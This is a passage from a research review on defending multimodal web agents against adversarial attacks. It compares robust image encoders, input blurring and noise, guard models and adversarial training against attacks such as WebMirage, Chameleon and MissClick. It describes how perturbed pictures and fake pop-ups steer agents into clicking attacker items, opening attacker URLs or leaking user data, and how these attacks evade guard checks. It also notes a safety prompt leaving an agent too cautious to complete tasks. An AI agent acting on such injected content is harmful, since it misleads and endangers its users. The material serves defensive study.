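QT-AFT, the method in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, adds detailed captions to FARE. A vision-language model describes each ImageNet photo in about 50 words. The method then searches for pixel changes that move the photo's embedding away from both its original position and the caption's embedding, and training pulls it back towards both. The captions mention colours, materials and backgrounds that class names leave out, so training encourages the encoder to retain these details.

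When the researchers replaced captions with class names, clean accuracy fell from 51.6% to 49.7% and accuracy under attack fell from 25.8% to 23.3%. Removing only the adjectives and adverbs from the captions lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points and accuracy under attack by 1.5, so descriptive words evidently help a little. No one appears to have tried captions that transcribe the text on a screen, which would be a natural extension for agents.

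With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, QT-AFT had higher clean accuracy than FARE but seemed slightly less robust. The apparent drop in robustness comes from one dataset, PCAM, which asks whether a tissue image shows cancer. FARE scored exactly 48.0% on PCAM with and without an attack, which suggests that it gave the same answer nearly every time. QT-AFT scored 60.7% without an attack and 28.4% with one. Without PCAM, QT-AFT averages 24.3% under attack and FARE averages 23.5%. An attack can't lower the score of a model that ignores the image, so a score under attack means little without the clean score.

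AdvFLYP, from Xing and colleagues, makes adversarial fine-tuning resemble CLIP's original training. It replaces ImageNet with a million images and captions from the web. Each training step alters a whole batch of images so that they no longer match their captions, then trains the encoder to match them again. AdvFLYP reached 55.8% clean accuracy and 37.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 51.4% and 32.2% for TeCoA. FARE kept more clean accuracy but was much less robust in this test.

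AdvFLYP shows that keeping an encoder's embeddings loosely close to CLIP's can preserve clean accuracy without making the encoder less robust, at least at 1/255. One term in its objective keeps the embedding of an altered image close to the original CLIP's embedding of the same image, and close to the new encoder's own embedding of the clean version. Adding this term to the basic method raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% and left accuracy under attack unchanged at about 35%. The method offers little protection against larger changes, since accuracy fell to about 4% under the strongest attack at 4/255.

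R-Adapt+ leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged. Nie and colleagues imitate the two changes they found in the early layers of robust encoders. A filter slightly blurs the image before it reaches CLIP, and software then replaces most of the first attention block's output with a fixed pattern:

new output = 0.8 · A + 0.2 · h

Here h is the block's usual output and A is the fixed pattern, optimised on 2,000 altered images. Average clean accuracy was 67.0%, close to ordinary CLIP's 69.8% and far above FARE's 56.2%.

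Accuracy falls by more than the average on some kinds of images. In a test of the method's components, it fell from 90.8% to 80.6% on food photos, but from 88.1% to 86.9% on everyday objects. Recognising a dish probably depends more on fine texture than recognising an everyday object does. Blurring could reduce accuracy on small print even more, and none of the paper's datasets consists of screenshots.

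R-Adapt+'s robustness is also doubtful, and the paper's scores on attacked images are less trustworthy than its scores on clean ones. Under this paper's attacks, FARE's average accuracy fell only from 56.2% to 52.8%, but it lost more than half of its accuracy in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* at the same budget. Such high scores would be expected if the researchers had prepared the attacked images on ordinary CLIP, though they don't say so. They also don't describe an attack designed to account for the filter and the fixed pattern.

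The method does work on a current model. Nie and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-VL-8B and tested it on 300 photos, with changes of up to 16/255. The share of correct answers under attack rose from 37.9% to 73.8%, with no loss on clean photos. The undefended model had answered every question about the clean photos correctly, so the questions were easy and wouldn't reveal a small loss of detail.

### When is the loss worth accepting?

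Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do. A hypothetical defence might lower success on ordinary tasks by 10 percentage points and attack success by 30 points. In this example, a completed task is worth 1 and a successful attack is worth −10.

If a share a of tasks comes under attack, the defence loses 0.10 on each of the remaining tasks and saves 0.30 × 10 = 3 on each attacked one. The two balance when

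0.10 · (1 − a) = 3 · a

which gives a = 0.10 / 3.10, or about 3.2%. The defence pays for itself once more than about one task in 31 comes under attack. More generally, with a clean loss of c, a reduction in attack success of d and a cost of L for each successful attack, the break-even share is

a = c / (c + d · L)

Whether a robust encoder is worth using depends heavily on how much harm a successful attack does. If the harm equals the value of a completed task, the encoder is worth using only when at least 25% of tasks are attacked. If the harm is 100 times as great, the threshold falls to about 0.33%. The same encoder could therefore be a poor choice for an agent that compares blankets and a good one for an agent that can transfer money.

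In Qian and Kang's figures, FARE loses 3 points of clean accuracy and reduces attack success by 24 points. With these figures, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.2% when the harm from an attack is ten times a task's value. This threshold may be too low, because a stronger attack could shrink the reduction. If the invented defence lowered attack success by only 10 points against a determined attacker, its threshold would rise from 3.2% to 9.1%.

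Small losses per click can also add up to a large loss per task. An agent that gets each click right 99% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, completes a 20-click task 82% of the time. If a robust encoder lowers the accuracy of each click to 98%, the agent completes only 67% of such tasks. The break-even calculation has to use this 15-point loss per task rather than the one-point loss per click.

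## Do other defences work better, alone or with a robust encoder?

Some other defences have reduced attack success more than robust encoders did in Qian and Kang's shopping test, but usually against attacks that weren't designed to get past them. Developers can clean up images before they reach the encoder, change how the agent's software names the elements on a page, check the page or the proposed click for signs of an attack, or train the agent on attacks. Researchers have mostly tested these defences without a robust encoder, so we mostly have to infer how well they would work with one.

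### WebMirage

The hardest test for several of these defences is WebMirage, an attack that Han and colleagues designed to target the agent's final click. The attacker alters one picture on the page, such as a product photo, by up to 16/255. The attacker has the model's weights and the agent's code while preparing the picture, but can't adjust it once it is on the page. An item's number can change between visits, so the attacker prepares the picture to work across many arrangements of the page. The attacker tries to control only the few words of the model's answer that determine the click, because the agent's software discards the rest.

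Across 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test shop, agents clicked the attacker's item 91.9% of the time on average. The researchers had used the same page arrangements when preparing the pictures, but new arrangements lowered the attack's success rate by only 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points in tests with an agent called SeeAct.

Han and colleagues also let SeeAct continue to the end of each task. It chose the attacker's item in 90.0% of runs and went on to complete the purchase, booking or other selection in 86.9%. Most of the other runs stopped because of page-loading errors, pop-ups or login requests, and few stopped because the agent changed course. The attacker's item was often a plausible answer to the request, so later pages might not have revealed a mistake.

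The tests used open-weight models such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, which newer models have since replaced. Images prepared on one model succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on closely related models, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models with a different architecture. The 91.9% figure is therefore a worst case for agents whose weights the attacker has, and a poor guide to closed commercial agents.

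None of these tests included a robust encoder. One would have fitted into LLaVA-1.5-13B, since Hossain and Imteaj have already tested FARE in a LLaVA model of that size. It might not have helped much at a perturbation limit of 16/255, which is four times the largest budget used to train the public FARE encoders. A smaller limit would give the encoder a better chance, but at 8/255 WebMirage's success rate against undefended agents on shopping tasks was still 73.2%, down from 93.8% at 16/255.

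### Compression, blur and noise

The simplest defences are meant to disrupt the attacker's pixel changes before the encoder receives the picture. JPEG compression discards fine detail, blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and random noise shifts each pixel value by a random amount. Han and colleagues applied each of these to every product picture on the page, including the attacker's. Clean accuracy starts at 100% because of how they selected the tasks.

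| Treatment of the pictures | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Attack success expected from lost accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% | 82.1% |
| Blur | 100% | 82.5% | 91.9% |
| Noise up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% | 82.9% |
| Noise up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% | 53.8% |

The last column is a rough estimate, not a figure from the paper. A treatment that makes an agent click at random will stop some attacks simply because the agent no longer works. Suppose the stronger noise breaks the agent in 41.5% of tasks, with or without an attack, and leaves the attack as effective as before in the rest. Attack success would then be

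91.9% × 0.585 = 53.8%

The measured rate was 45.7%. The noise lowered attack success by 46 points, but on this estimate only about 8 of those points were real protection, and the rest came from damage to the agent. The weaker noise gave almost no real protection. Blurring did best by this measure, lowering attack success by 9.4 points without reducing clean accuracy, though more than four in five attacks still worked. The blur may have preserved clean accuracy because it covered only the product pictures and left the page's text sharp.

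Random noise looks far better in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, which introduced Chameleon, an attack that uses an altered picture to make an agent open a web address of the attacker's choice. On pages imitating RedNote, a Chinese social media site, Chameleon succeeded 60.75% of the time against LLaVA-1.5-13B and 26.42% of the time against OS-Atlas. Adding noise of up to 8/255 to uploaded images cut these rates to 11.84% and 1.09%. WebMirage still succeeded 81.4% of the time under noise of the same strength.

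The size of the attackers' changes can't explain the difference. Chameleon could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, twice as much as WebMirage could, so noise should have been less effective at covering Chameleon's changes.

The difference more likely comes from how much of the model's answer each attack has to control. Chameleon succeeds only if the agent produces the whole command and web address exactly, whereas WebMirage needs only a click on the right element. Suppose noise leaves each required token correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A 5-token answer would then be correct 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time, but a 40-token answer only 0.95⁴⁰ = 13% of the time. The two tests also used different sites and mostly different models, and WebMirage was much more successful to begin with, so it may have been able to weaken more before failing.

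Weak noise seems nearly sufficient in the Chameleon result but probably not worth using in the WebMirage result. An attacker can use either attack, or prepare pictures that work despite the noise. Neither paper reports testing such pictures, so even the 81.4% may understate how often an attacker could succeed. Seip and Hein's attack regained part of its success against JPEG compression once they adapted it.

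The Chameleon paper also shows photographs that visibly lost quality with noise at 8/255, which would matter to human visitors on a site for photographers or artists. It doesn't report how the noise affected the agents' ordinary accuracy.

Compression and blur look almost perfect against MissClick, Ran and Zhao's attack on the click-locating models OS-Atlas and UGround. The table gives the share of elements the models located correctly without an attack, then the share of attacks that moved the click onto the attacker's chosen element.

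| Treatment of the screenshot | OS-Atlas: clean accuracy | OS-Atlas: attack success | UGround: clean accuracy | UGround: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 44.9% | 88.3% | 62.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 4.6% | 87.5% | 3.8% |
| Blur | 80.8% | 3.1% | 87.7% | 2.3% |

At the same JPEG quality setting, compression removed about 90% of MissClick's successes on OS-Atlas and 94% on UGround, but less than a fifth of WebMirage's. One possible reason is that MissClick prepares each image for a single screenshot and request, whereas WebMirage's images have to work on many versions of a page, which may also help them withstand other changes.

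Compression was less effective against a version of MissClick that only has to move the click off the correct element. It reduced that version's success rate from 75.1% to 19.6% on OS-Atlas and from 72.9% to 16.8% on UGround. Ran and Zhao didn't design any of these images to withstand compression or blur, and they caution that the results don't establish robustness against an attacker who does.

### Random element names

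Many agents choose from a list of named elements, so an attacker has to make the model output a particular element's name. Han and colleagues tried replacing short names such as "A" with random codes such as "D7F3C9", which change at every step and which the agent's software matches to the elements. Six characters with 16 possible values each give about 16.8 million codes, and the attacker can't know which one the software will assign to the altered picture.

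On 630 shopping tasks with five models, this cut WebMirage's average success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but it also cut average clean accuracy from 100% to 15.9% (ranging from 5.3% for MiniCPM-o to 29.4% for Phi-3-Vision). If the codes had only stopped the agents from working in 84.1% of tasks, the attack would have succeeded about 14.9% of the time (93.8% × 0.159). The measured rate is only slightly lower, so this test gives little evidence that random names protect an agent that still works.

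Random names may be more useful than this result suggests, because the models had probably had little practice with such codes. Han and colleagues suggest that training might restore the models' accuracy, but leave open whether the defence would still work after that training. A model that learned to match any product with its code might also find the code for the attacker's product. Seip and Hein's attention attack, for instance, makes the model favour a product wherever it appears, and a capable model could then look up that product's code. Random names also don't protect agents that give click coordinates.

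### Checking the page or the proposed action

Han and colleagues tested three defences that other researchers had designed for web agents. WebSentinel searches a page's text for malicious instructions. The consistency check from Wu and colleagues' VWA-Adv study captions each picture separately and compares the captions with what the agent reports seeing. WebGuard rates how risky an action is before the agent performs it.

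| Defence | Clean accuracy | WebMirage's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| WebSentinel | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Consistency check | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| WebGuard | 100% | 91.9% |

These defences failed mainly because they are designed to detect signs that WebMirage doesn't produce. The altered picture adds no instructions to the page's text, and clicking on a product is normal for a shopping agent. WebGuard made no difference to either number. The defences may still work against the attacks they were built for, but a developer couldn't rely on them to catch altered pixels.

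Chameleon's attack tries to make the agent open an unrelated web address, which is a more suspicious action. In that paper's tests, a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each proposed action with the user's request and stopped the agent if the two seemed inconsistent. On pages imitating a music site, this lowered attack success with OS-Atlas only from 43.75% to 36.42%. The checker also blocked some harmless actions and added delay and cost at every step. A fixed rule did much better in Qian and Kang's test of Verify-then-Act, where attack success fell to 12%, but its task was easier because it only had to compare prices.

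A warning in the agent's instructions had almost no effect on Chameleon. Telling LLaVA-1.5-13B to follow the user's request and ignore injected malicious instructions reduced the attack's success rate on RedNote only from 60.75% to 60.21%. An altered picture contains no instruction that the model could recognise and ignore.

*WARD* describes a guard model, a separate model that watches for attacks. It reads both the screenshot and the page's code. Its developers trained it on about 177,000 samples from 719 popular websites and platforms, then trained it further against an attacker model that kept looking for ways past it. They claim "nearly perfect recall" on attacks unlike those in the training data, meaning that it catches almost all of them, with few false alarms. The guard runs alongside the agent, so it adds no delay.

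A guard like this needs an extremely low false-alarm rate because it checks every step. A 1% false-alarm rate per step would interrupt about 18% of harmless 20-step tasks. WARD was trained to detect malicious instructions in page code and on the screen, so its recall figure doesn't show how well it detects small pixel changes. A guard that reads screenshots also needs its own image encoder, which an attacker could target.

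### Training the agent and the attacker together

Liu and colleagues trained the agent itself to withstand readable injections, with a method called DMAST. The attacker adds fake forms and messages to the page to get the user's private data. One model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, plays both agent and attacker under different instructions. The two roles share weights, so learning to attack may also help the model defend.

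Training has three stages. First, the model learns to imitate successful runs by a larger version of Gemma 3, both as agent and as attacker. Next, it sees attacked pages together with the correct action for the clean page and a line of reasoning that concerns only the user's task. The reasoning never mentions the attack, so the model learns to carry on with the task instead of stopping to discuss the fake message. In the last stage, agent and attacker play against each other many times and receive these scores:

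| Outcome | Agent's score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completes the task and keeps the data safe | +1 | −1 |
| Agent fails the task but keeps the data safe | −1 | −1 |
| Agent reveals the data | −1 | +1 |

An agent that refuses to do anything scores −1, the same as one that leaks a password, so it can't do well by being overcautious. For each task, the software runs a group of attempts and compares each score r with the group's average r̄:

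A = (r − r̄) / (σ + a small constant)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, and A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the actions in that attempt. If one of four attempts scores +1 and the others score −1, the average is −0.5 and σ is about 0.87. The successful attempt gets an A of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6. If all four attempts score the same, A is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues therefore chose training tasks in which both sides sometimes won.

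They tested the result on two sets of attacked tasks. The first was 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, which was not used in training. The second was a set of simpler web exercises from MiniWob++ that they had kept out of the training. A task counted as completed only if the agent also kept the data safe.

| Agent | VisualWebArena: data leaked | VisualWebArena: task completed | MiniWob++: data leaked | MiniWob++: task completed |
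|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.2% | 6.2% | 18.9% | 14.0% |
| Untrained, with safety prompt | 8.2% | 3.1% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| DMAST | 21.4% | 10.2% | 10.8% | 25.7% |
| DMAST with safety prompt | 7.2% | 8.2% | 4.5% | 25.0% |

DMAST roughly halved the leaks on both sets. The share of VisualWebArena tasks completed rose from 6.2% to 10.2%, but this could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of two to three percentage points. The rise on MiniWob++ is too large to be due to chance. Most of the reduction in leaks came from the last stage of training, which lowered the VisualWebArena leak rate from 36.7% to 21.4%.

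A safety prompt alone prevented more leaks than DMAST did. Liu and colleagues argue that the prompt made the agent too cautious to act, and task completion on VisualWebArena did fall to 3.1%. On MiniWob++, however, the prompt didn't lower task completion. The best case for using the prompt and DMAST together also comes from MiniWob++, where the agent with both leaked less and completed far more tasks than with the prompt alone.

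These results are of limited use for predicting how current agents would perform. The best version completed only about a tenth of the VisualWebArena tasks, which Liu and colleagues attribute largely to the small model. The attacker in the final tests was a fixed model that had not trained against the finished agent, so an attacker trained against that agent might do better. None of the attacks used small pixel changes.

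### When attackers adapt to the defence

Attackers can defeat most current defences against pop-ups if they know how those defences work. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 test pages based on ten real websites. Each page shows a pop-up with an ordinary-looking message, such as a notice that the session has expired, but its button leads to a harmful download or a page the attacker controls. The attacker knows how each defence works but doesn't have its weights, and can revise the pop-up after seeing how the defence responds.

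The average compromise rate was 91.87% across ten defences for agents that receive only screenshots, and 91.99% across eleven defences for agents that also receive a list of page elements. An attack counted as a compromise only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as typing into a fake sign-in form or downloading a file. The defences included tools that inspect the page, tools that check proposed actions, and changes to the agent's instructions.

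Averages this high leave room for only a few good defences. If the ten defences count equally and nine of them failed every time, the tenth would still have had a compromise rate of 18.7%, because

10 × 91.87% − 9 × 100% = 18.7%

By the same calculation, every defence for agents with an element list must have had a rate of at least about 11.9%. Zhang and colleagues include WARD among these defences, so it can't have protected agents perfectly on these pages, but it may have done better than the others.

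The benchmark excludes small pixel changes, so it doesn't test the attacks that a robust encoder is trained to resist. The harmful address doesn't appear in the screenshot, so a defence that inspects only the picture can't determine where the button leads. Software could check the link's destination before each click, but it would still need a reliable way to tell harmful addresses from safe ones.

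### Which defences could add to a robust encoder?

The benefit of adding a second defence depends on how many attacks it stops that the first one misses. Suppose a robust encoder stops 30% of attacks and blurring stops 20%. If they stop different attacks, 50% of attacks still succeed when both are used. If they work independently, 56% succeed (0.7 × 0.8). If blurring stops only attacks that the encoder would have stopped anyway, 70% succeed, the same as with the encoder alone.

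Blurring and compression probably overlap heavily with a robust encoder, since all three make fine pixel patterns matter less. Nie and colleagues found that the first layer of a FARE encoder acts like a slight blur. FARE already lowers reading accuracy, and blurring or compressing the whole screenshot could lower it further by making small text harder to read. Treating only the product pictures, as in the WebMirage tests, would be safer.

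Random noise is a more interesting defence to combine with a robust encoder, because the encoder might reduce the accuracy lost to noise. At 16/255, noise lowered the clean accuracy of agents with ordinary encoders by 41.5 points. A robust encoder already withstands many changes chosen by an attacker, and random changes usually do much less damage, so an agent with a robust encoder might keep working under noise that breaks an ordinary agent. This is a guess, and a meaningful test would need an attacker who prepares images against both defences.

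DMAST could complement a robust encoder in a different way, since it deals with messages that the encoder is supposed to pass on. Together they would cover two kinds of attack, but might not improve protection against either. Developers should keep the robust encoder's weights fixed, as with any later training. For a guard model such as WARD, the obvious step is to give the guard a robust encoder too. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, WAInjectBench, in which some detectors largely failed on changes too small for people to see.

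A fixed rule on the agent's actions should overlap least with a robust encoder, because the rule doesn't depend on how the agent reads the picture. It also appears to be the only defence with published results in combination with a robust encoder. In Qian and Kang's test, adding FARE to Verify-then-Act lowered attack success by an amount small enough to be due to chance. The rule worked there because the attacker's item broke a condition that software could check. In many WebMirage tasks, the attacker's item would have met the user's stated conditions, so a rule would not have blocked it. In those tasks, the agent would still depend on its encoder and language model to resist the altered picture.
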